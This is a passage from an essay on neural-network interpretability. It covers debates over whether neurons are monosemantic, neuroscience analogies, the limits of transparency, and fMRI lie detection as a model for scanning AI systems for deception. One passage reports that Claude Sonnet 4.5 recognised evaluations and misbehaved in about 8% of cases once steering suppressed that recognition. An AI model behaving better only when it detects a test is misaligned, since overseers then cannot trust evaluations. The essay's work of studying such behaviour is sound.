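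Rare features are the likeliest to be missing. Suppose a feature is active on one token in ten million and then accounts for 1% of the squared length of the activations. Leaving it out adds about

0.01 × 0.0000001 = 0.000000001

to the share of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training has almost no reason to spend an entry on it. A dictionary could reconstruct 99% of everything in a model's activations and still have no entry for a plan that the model forms only in rare circumstances. The raw recording would contain that plan, but nobody would know which combination of numbers to look at.

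### The claim that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, helped establish the view that neurons are tangled, but he rejected it in an October 2026 essay. He argues that he and others misread the early evidence, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

Cammarata starts with the examples that had convinced the field. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had also found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the dog neurons were storing the car feature together and that later neurons would recover it from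 the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does so, and he knows of no other published circuit where this happens.

He also retrained the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a good test because, under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

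Cammarata gives preliminary figures from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that much of what still looks like a mixture arises because neurons expand to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

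These percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be before it counts. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* at high activations, and at weaker ones also to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone has to decide whether those are one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against taking any single score too seriously. Counting poles separately also improves the result, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for positive activations and one for negative, becomes two poles with one job each.

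### Goodfire's tests of sparsity and description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, tests the claim more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this design divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every run. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept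 that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, another model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages in which the neuron fired. It could also predict the neuron's activation on each token. To test these predictions, the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted the predicted values where it would have been highly active. This undid 73% of the increase in loss that the best possible substitute would have undone. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best substitute would have undone 0.008 of that, the predictions undid about 0.0058. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

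That last result is the most impressive, because an agent with a wrong idea of what a neuron detects would be unlikely to manage it. The 95% figure sounds better than it is, because most passages don't make a given neuron fire. If a neuron fires in 1% of ordinary passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for those passages and for the rest, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out will make the neuron fire.

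Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reached part of the same conclusion in January 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* showed that MLP neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Researchers have mostly judged neurons by what activates them. Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme instead examine what neurons contribute to the output. This is possible because an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John", which explains a pairing that otherwise looks arbitrary. An automated description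 based only on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron could still pass this test if it added one concept when its activation was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were more scattered, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

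Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful in practice. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. These results would be surprising if neurons mixed unrelated concepts too thoroughly to be useful. But the trained classifiers' advantage suggests that combinations of neurons contain information that is hard to get from neurons chosen one at a time.

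### Objections to the audits

Some critics accept the measurements but think they show less than Goodfire suggests. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai tested how many neurons 23 open-weight models needed for each token if their loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to inspect those the largest model uses for one token.

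The group also found that Goodfire had left out a "shared" expert, which processes every token. When that expert is included, Goodfire's own rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. These findings show that a large model's answer would still need a long explanation even if its neurons were readable. They don't show that individual neurons are polysemantic, and the group has yet to publish its planned test of the 90% figure.

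An average rise of 2.9% in loss could also hide serious damage on a few tokens. Suppose the normal loss is 2, which means the model gives the right token a probability of about 14%. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, their loss would increase to 7.8, and the right token's probability would drop to 0.04%. The choice of test texts therefore matters, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues. The post asks for tests on harder material, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, strings of gibberish, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These are closer to the cases where someone would most want an explanation.

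Reactions from established researchers were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, and thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata himself concedes that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

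Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose function a person can name. Hilton's is the share of a model's computation that anyone can explain, which also requires knowing how those neurons work together.

### Is superposition still needed?

The theoretical case for superposition doesn't depend on the cat-and-car neuron. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, a forum comment from before the dispute, argues that when features are sparse, a network trained for long enough on a complex problem would be inefficient if it didn't overlap them. On that view, we need to explain why single neurons ever match single features. There is also direct evidence from AlexNet, an early image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness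 and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than its neurons did. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata could answer that its neurons are messy for the same architectural reasons.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that if features overlapped everywhere, interference would cause too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons.

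GPT-3's 4.7 million MLP neurons each add a vector to a stream of only 12,288 numbers, so there are 384 neurons for every dimension. Even if each neuron had exactly one job, most of their output vectors would have to overlap. The stream also has no natural units to inspect. Rotating all its directions together and adjusting the weights on either side to match would change the individual numbers but not the model's answers (again leaving out the rescaling step). MLP neurons are different because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so a rotation would change the computation. So it is quite possible that Cammarata is right about neurons and that researchers still need sparse autoencoders or something similar to interpret what the neurons add to the stream.

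Researchers disagree partly because they define "a single meaning" differently. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five tests they use to decide whether a unit has one: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, fits a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split further. A unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron arguably fails the first, since password crackers and Gospels have little in common, but passes the fourth. Scores were low in 2023 mainly because researchers asked what activates a neuron, and high in 2026 partly because they asked what it does.

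### Mixed selectivity in the cortex

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in neurons they recorded one at a time with electrodes. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two pictures and later either recognise or reproduce it. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in one of the two tasks, in ways that were not just the sum of separate responses to each part. Activity across the population had more independent dimensions on correct trials than on errors, which suggests that the mixing helps.

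A small example shows how. Let a be 1 if the picture is a cat and b be 1 if the task is to reproduce the sequence, and suppose the animal should look left if exactly one of these is true. No weighted sum of a and b can pick out those cases with a single threshold. Now add a mixed neuron, m, that is 1 only when a and b are both 1:

score = a + b − 2m

The score is 0 when neither is true, 1 when exactly one is true, and 0 when both are, so a later neuron can get the answer from it. But m would look unreliable to a researcher who varied only the picture, because it responds to cats in one task and not in the other. Superposition squeezes many features into few neurons, whereas m is an extra neuron that adds no information beyond a and b but makes the answer easier to extract. Both kinds of mixing make it hard to give each neuron one simple label.

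Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that biological constraints favor neurons that each track one variable. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Suppose two independent variables, u and v, each range evenly from −1 to 1. If one neuron tracks u and another tracks v, each needs a baseline rate of 1 to avoid going negative, so each fires at an average rate of 1. The neurons could instead track the mixtures (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, which carry the same information. But each mixture ranges from −1.41 to 1.41, so each neuron would need a baseline of 1.41, and the 41% increase in average firing would use more energy.

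This depends on u and v taking extreme values together. If their sizes instead always add up to 1 or less, the mixtures range only from −0.71 to 0.71, and mixing saves 29%. Whittington and Dorrell use this condition to explain why grid cells, which normally fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, sometimes shift their pattern towards rewards.

Their theory also allows for neurons like Rigotti's. They discuss a small artificial network that must sort four points into two groups by the same "exactly one is true" rule as above, with a third input that also separates the groups by some distance. When that distance is large, the network uses two neurons that respond directly to the third input, but when it is small, the network uses four neurons, one for each combination. A researcher who knows the task can tell from the neurons which method the network has learned. Whittington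 and Dorrell conclude that the brain may be more interpretable than many people think, though they concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. In vision, researchers often don't know exactly what task the neurons are solving, which makes it much harder to tell whether a mixed response is a jumble of several variables or the one variable the task needs.

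## Does complete access make a system transparent?

Josh Batson expected full access to make language models easier to understand than people. Amodei has a more ambitious goal, a tool that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Hopes like these rest on an argument from access:

1. Brains are opaque mainly because nobody can measure them well.
2. Researchers can measure a neural network completely.
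3. Researchers can therefore make neural networks transparent.

The claim about measuring networks holds for anyone who has the weights, but the claim about brains is less certain. The argument also assumes that complete measurement is enough to explain a system. We can test both ideas on systems that researchers have measured far better than the human brain, starting with a computer chip.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

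In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. That team used the resulting wiring map to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

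Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game without a player, because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play. They could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

Researchers have no way to check whether an explanation of a brain is right, but engineers already know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, small stores that hold one number each. An arithmetic unit adds them and writes the result to a register. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A method that worked on the chip should lead a researcher towards this description.

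| Method | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Groups that store values, invert signals or connect registers to other parts | How the groups run a program |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | What those transistors do |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | The examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
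| Compare the activity of 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | The simple rules behind the coordination |
| Average the activity in each region, much as fMRI does | Rhythms that resemble those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences, one false one and one omission | What the regions pass to each other |
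| Reduce all 3,510 transistors to six patterns of activity | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | What the chip does with the data |

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. About as many made no difference, 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call some of those 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

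A faulty part can break a single game without being specific to that game. Suppose a fault stops an adder from carrying a 1 out of the lowest binary digit. Adding 1 to 4 still works, since 100 + 001 = 101, which is 5. Adding 1 to 3 should give 100, or 4, but without the carry it gives 010, or 2. If only *Donkey Kong* needs such a carry before its first frame, only *Donkey Kong* will fail.

The test of influence between regions, called Granger causality, asks whether region X's past helps to predict region Y once we already know Y's past:

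strength = ln(error variance without X / error variance with X)

If including X cuts the variance of the prediction errors from 4 to 2, the strength is ln 2, or 0.69. If X doesn't improve the predictions, the strength is zero. On the chip, the method correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. During *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. For *Donkey Kong*, it also suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

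The six patterns came closest to something a chip designer would recognise. But Jonas and Kording identified the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data is "in no way sufficient to allow a real understanding of the brain". Their experiment supports this for the methods they used, but they deliberately chose standard ones instead of designing experiments to suit the chip. They think disabling transistors would have taught them much more if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have looked for one.

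The study also did not include the chip's equivalent of activation patching. A researcher could run a program that adds 2 and 3, save the contents of a register, and copy them into a run that adds 2 and 4. If the program then printed 5 instead of 6, the register probably held the sum. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on recordings and routine analysis, but much weaker evidence about what a researcher could learn from well-chosen experiments.

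### How far a designed chip resembles a trained network

Studying parts one at a time is more promising in a trained network than in a chip, because the two store their abilities in different places. *Donkey Kong* is a program on a cartridge, and the processor runs it with the same circuits it uses for *Space Invaders*, so nobody could have found the game in the transistors. Training puts a language model's knowledge into its weights rather than a separate program, so a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge reveals something the model has learned.

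The difference is only partial, because a prompt works partly like a program. The same weights can translate a poem or correct a spreadsheet, depending on the prompt. A neuron that seems essential for spreadsheets might do something much more general, like the adder that *Donkey Kong* used.

In another respect, the chip should be easier to explain, because a small team designed it from modules with names and specifications. A short and correct explanation therefore existed before anyone simulated it. Nobody knows whether a language model has such an explanation. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* similarly points out that we don't know what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise it. Without distinct modules, a complete explanation might be nearly as long as a list of the system's parts.

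Jonas and Kording also noted in 2017 that researchers had made some progress in understanding networks that classify images but understood little about more complex ones, even though people had built them all. They suggested that if the brain learns in a similar way, it may be hard to understand for the same reason.

### What wiring maps have allowed researchers to predict

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the oldest test of whether a wiring map can explain an animal's behavior. White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its neurons in 1986. A year earlier, Chalfie and colleagues (1985) had combined the wiring data with experiments in which they killed single neurons with a laser, and identified the small circuit that makes the worm back away when something touches its head. But forty years later, nobody can calculate from the map alone what a worm will do next.

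Part of the problem is missing measurements, as the argument from access implies. The map of the worm's wiring doesn't include the strengths of the connections. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, for 23,433 pairs in total. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

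A map of a brain's connections can help predict some of its responses when researchers combine it with reasonable assumptions about how neurons work. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used it to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used each neuron's likely chemical messenger to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested.

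Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual motion pathways, assumed that the pathways' purpose is to detect motion, and trained the network's unknown values for that task. The artificial neurons responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. Wiring and a good guess about the task were enough to predict the activity of individual cell types. Neither simulation can predict what a free-flying fly will do, which also depends on hunger, recent experience and chemicals that the simulations leave out.

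Researchers on the MICrONS project (2025) recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched films, then mapped the wiring in around a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, even after allowing for how close together they were. A model trained on the recordings also predicted responses to new kinds of images. But the mapped tissue is only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and many of the axons in it come from neurons outside it.

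Better measurement has clearly made these animals' brains easier to understand, so the first step of the argument is partly right. But the best predictions are about circuits whose function researchers could already guess. Researchers can't guess as well what most of a mammal's cortex does, or most of a language model.

### Several explanations for one small network

Even a network small enough to draw on a napkin can be ambiguous. Take the rule from the previous section, under which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a network has two neurons in its first layer:

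h₁ = 2a + b  h₂ = a + 2b

The next layer adds them to get s, and the output is (s − 2 × max(0, s − 3)) / 3.

| Inputs a, b | h₁ | h₂ | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

One researcher might propose that h₁ detects "at least one input is on", because it is above zero in exactly those cases, and that h₂ detects "both are on" by reaching 3. The output is then 1 when h₁ detects something and h₂ doesn't. Another researcher might swap the two roles. Both explanations fit every number in the table, and the table already includes every possible input, so further recordings can't show which is right.

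Patching can test the two researchers' accounts. If we run the network on 0, 0 but copy in h₁ from the run on 1, 1, then s is 3 and the output is 1. The first account predicts this, and the second predicts 0. If we copy h₂ instead, the output is again 1, but only the second account predicts it. Each account fails one test because the network adds the two neurons together, and they don't have separate roles.

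Interventions don't always settle the question as clearly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the same rule. The network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation of certain kinds. They tested the two main interpretability strategies.

One strategy first looks for a circuit, a subset of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interprets its parts. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that made no errors, and more than one consistent interpretation of each. The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Researchers judge the match by swapping activations between runs, as in the example above, and calculating

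accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

Each account of the two-neuron network scores 1/2 on the two swaps above. In the trained network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both scored a perfect 1. Each algorithm also fitted the network in several places.

Networks this small may exaggerate the problem, because many explanations can fit four possible inputs, whereas an explanation of a language model would have to fit millions of texts. But a language model also has far more parts where an algorithm might seem to fit, too many for anyone to check.

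Some differences between explanations are harmless, as when a biologist and a chemist both explain digestion correctly at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring the competing explanations to cover the same behaviour in the same kind of terms. They suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network well enough, or adopt stricter criteria to narrow the choice. The first option may be fine for an engineer who wants to change one behaviour. It is riskier if two explanations fit every test so far but predict different behaviour in an untested situation.

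*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation like a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. Neuroscientists have reason to do the same. The paper cites a study in which research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. Poor measurement may have contributed to that disagreement, but it cannot explain the ambiguity in Méloux and colleagues' networks, because the researchers had every number in them.

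### Success with poor recordings as a reason for optimism

Neuroscientists have learned a lot with bad instruments, which also gives some reason for optimism about understanding neural networks. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats found an electric current through certain parts of the brain rewarding. Robert Heath reported similar effects in people in 1963, and the method has worked in every vertebrate that researchers have tried. They had only a few electrodes, each much larger than a neuron. They couldn't pause a brain, copy it or run it again on the same input, and they lacked modern methods for analysing data.

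If a team were given an unfamiliar AI system under the same restrictions and asked to find the parts that signal reward, most people would expect the team to fail. Brains must then be easier to interpret than today's networks in at least some ways. Evolution never selected brains for being easy to understand, so engineers who aim for interpretability should be able to do better.

This argument nearly reverses the argument from access. On this view, brains are surprisingly readable despite poor access, and the hope of making networks readable depends on building them differently.

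The main reply is that brains are more modular. Long connections take up space and energy, so neurons that work together often sit close together, and a crude electrode can affect many cells with related functions. The neurons in a transformer's MLP layer have no comparable arrangement. Shuffling their order, and moving their weights with them, would leave every output unchanged. An electrode that averaged over 1,000 neighbouring artificial neurons would therefore usually cover an arbitrary collection. This explains why large electrodes work better in brains, but it doesn't imply that a brain's detailed computations are easier to explain. Olds and Milner found where to stimulate a rat to make it press a lever, but not how the rat recognised the lever or decided to press it.

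The comparison may also make neuroscience look better than it should, because neuroscience has had many more researcher-years of work than interpretability and its successes are better known than its failures. Still, the conclusion about design has some support. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture and called the result "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand", though that network is much smaller than today's leading models.

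### What two laboratories with full access decided

Google DeepMind and Anthropic can record and change anything in their own models, so their experience tests the argument more directly. Interpretability teams at both companies have given up complete understanding as their main goal.

DeepMind's team explained its decision in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, and wrote that near-complete explanations "still feel far out of reach". Technical problems such as superposition and self-repair were part of the reason. Models had also changed. A modern agent may write long chains of reasoning, use tools and take many turns, with random choices along the way, so an explanation of one token covers very little of what it does.

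Sparse autoencoders were a particular disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately they reconstructed activations, but couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that distinguish people and places a model has information about from those it doesn't.

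The team now starts with a practical problem and tries the simplest methods first. Its leading example is an audit by Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers therefore used a steering vector, which in its simplest form is the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts:

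x′ = x − α × (activation for "test" prompt − activation for "real" prompt)

The number α sets the strength of the change. If the two prompts gave (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and with α = 1 an activation of (5, 4) would become (3, 4). When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They only partly understood what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. Steering, like electrical current in a rat's brain, can work long before anyone can explain how. It can also have side effects, so researchers still have to check that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test.

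Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break models into understandable components and describe how they interact, but now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, has worked better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

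Lindsey's reasons for studying models' internals have little to do with whether complete understanding is possible. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, and explaining them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

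Both decisions therefore reflect how long the work might take as well as how hard it is. DeepMind's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. It says it cannot rule out that more ambitious research will succeed. Goodfire has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from its own work on open-weight models, and AI agents that run experiments may reduce the work a thorough study requires. But if complete access quickly led to complete explanations, the two teams behind these decisions would have been among the first to see it happen.

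Batson's prediction could still come true even if models remain mostly unexplained, because people know so little about how humans think.

### Five meanings of transparency

People who call a system transparent may mean quite different things:

- **Recordable:** an investigator can capture what happens inside it.
- **Decodable:** an investigator can infer particular information, such as a word, from the recording.
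- **Explainable:** an investigator can describe the steps that produce a behaviour, and the description holds up when someone changes those steps.
- **Predictable:** an investigator can say what the system will do in a new situation.
- **Certifiable:** an investigator can guarantee that it will stay within stated limits for every input of a stated kind.

| Meaning | Living human brain | Language model with full access |
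|---|---|---|
| Recordable | Coarsely as a whole, or in detail for a tiny sample of neurons | Completely, for any input that someone runs |
| Decodable | Attempted speech very well, and the gist of some perceptions | Many kinds of information, with some invented details |
| Explainable | Some reflexes and parts of early sensory processing | Some behaviours and many single neurons, but not whole answers |
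| Predictable | Often from habits and circumstances, rarely from recordings | By running a copy, much less from an explanation |
| Certifiable | No | Narrow properties of small networks only |

Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee having the others. Someone may be able to predict that a colleague will order coffee without knowing anything about the colleague's brain. Developers can predict a language model's reply by running the same model with the same random numbers, but this requires no understanding and works only for prompts that someone has thought to try. An explanation is valuable when it predicts behaviour in cases that nobody has run. testingthewaters proposes checking whether an explanation helps a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. An accurate account of thousands of neurons could still fail this test.

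Certification doesn't always require an explanation either. If a neuron has weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a constant of zero and inputs between 0 and 1, its weighted sum can't exceed 0.5, whatever the neuron detects. Researchers can calculate such limits layer by layer through a small network and sometimes prove that its output will stay in a safe range. In a large model, the calculated range usually becomes too wide to be useful. If it doubled at every layer, it would be 1,024 times as wide after ten layers.

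Testing a model can't make up for not understanding how it works. If a failure happens with probability p on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in a million tries, a developer would need to run about three million tests with no failures. The result would apply only to inputs like those tested, and someone trying to break the model would choose different ones.

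By this standard, the old microprocessor is far ahead of brains and language models. An adder for two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry has 131,072 possible inputs, so an engineer can check them all and then rely on the adder in a larger circuit. Nobody has found parts of a language model with such exact specifications. The summary of Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be helpful alongside other methods. At those rates, a monitor would miss about 19% of the times a concept was active, and some of the missed concepts might be dangerous. Nanda said in the interview that he saw no realistic prospect of "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

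## Scanning for deception in people and in models

In April 2025, Amodei proposed that developers give each leading model a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults. These include tendencies to lie or seek power, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Developers would use the scan alongside training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

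He wants to look inside models because a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He writes that questioning it is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. Neuroscientists had already tried to avoid the same problem in people by using fMRI.

### Lie detection with fMRI

In most fMRI studies of lying, researchers tell the participants when to lie. *fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) describes an early study in which each participant received two playing cards and had to admit having one and deny having the other. In a mock-crime study by Andrew Kozel's team, participants took either a ring or a watch, put it in a locker, and then denied taking either, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. Researchers treat the difference in BOLD signal between lies and true answers as the sign of lying.

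Differences in brain activity between lying and telling the truth are fairly consistent when averaged over groups of people. Farah and colleagues combined 28 comparisons from 23 studies and found that lying tended to increase activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the insula. But no region was more active in all or nearly all of the studies.

Studies of fMRI lie detection report accuracies between 69% and 100% for individuals. These figures look good compared with unaided human judgement, which distinguishes strangers' lies from truths only about 54% of the time, according to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013). Two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, started selling fMRI lie detection in 2006, claiming up to 90% accuracy.

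But a detector also has to avoid flagging people who are telling the truth. In a later study, Kozel's team selected participants whose lies an earlier scan had detected. Some then committed a second mock crime, and all denied it. The method flagged 100% of the guilty participants and 67% of the innocent ones as lying.

Something other than lying may cause the activity. Hakun and colleagues had people choose a number between 3 and 8 and later scanned them while they looked at a series of numbers. The supposed lie regions responded more to the chosen number even when participants said nothing about it. Choosing a number makes it memorable, just as stealing a watch makes the watch memorable, so the scans may have detected memory or attention. Inferring deception from this activity is therefore another case of reverse inference.

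Lee, Niu and colleagues tackled this problem in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024) and also let their 33 participants choose whether to lie. Each participant saw two ways of splitting money with a stranger, such as $10 for one and $7 for the other, and told the stranger which option paid the stranger more. A lie could bring the participant the larger share. Given one average scan of a person's lies and one of the same person's true messages, a classifier trained on the other participants identified which was which 78.8% of the time.

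For single messages, its AUC was only 0.566. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true statement, so guessing gives 0.5.

The classifier also worked on a version of the game without lies, in which participants could only say which option they wanted the stranger to choose. It distinguished selfish choices from generous ones 69.7% of the time, so it had partly learned to detect selfishness. Lee and colleagues then adjusted it to ignore what the two games had in common. It could still distinguish lies from true messages (AUC 0.560) and from merely selfish messages (AUC 0.533). This is evidence of a signal specific to lying, but the signal is far too weak to show whether a single statement is a lie.

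### Laboratory lies and real ones

A participant told to lie is following the researcher's instructions, and the lie is about something trivial, with almost nothing at stake. A defendant, by contrast, may have told the same story for years and may go to prison if nobody believes it. In one study, memorised lies produced less activity than unrehearsed ones in all but one of the regions the researchers had linked to deception. Strong emotion may increase activity even when someone is telling the truth, since telling the truth about a painful event can take as much effort as lying.

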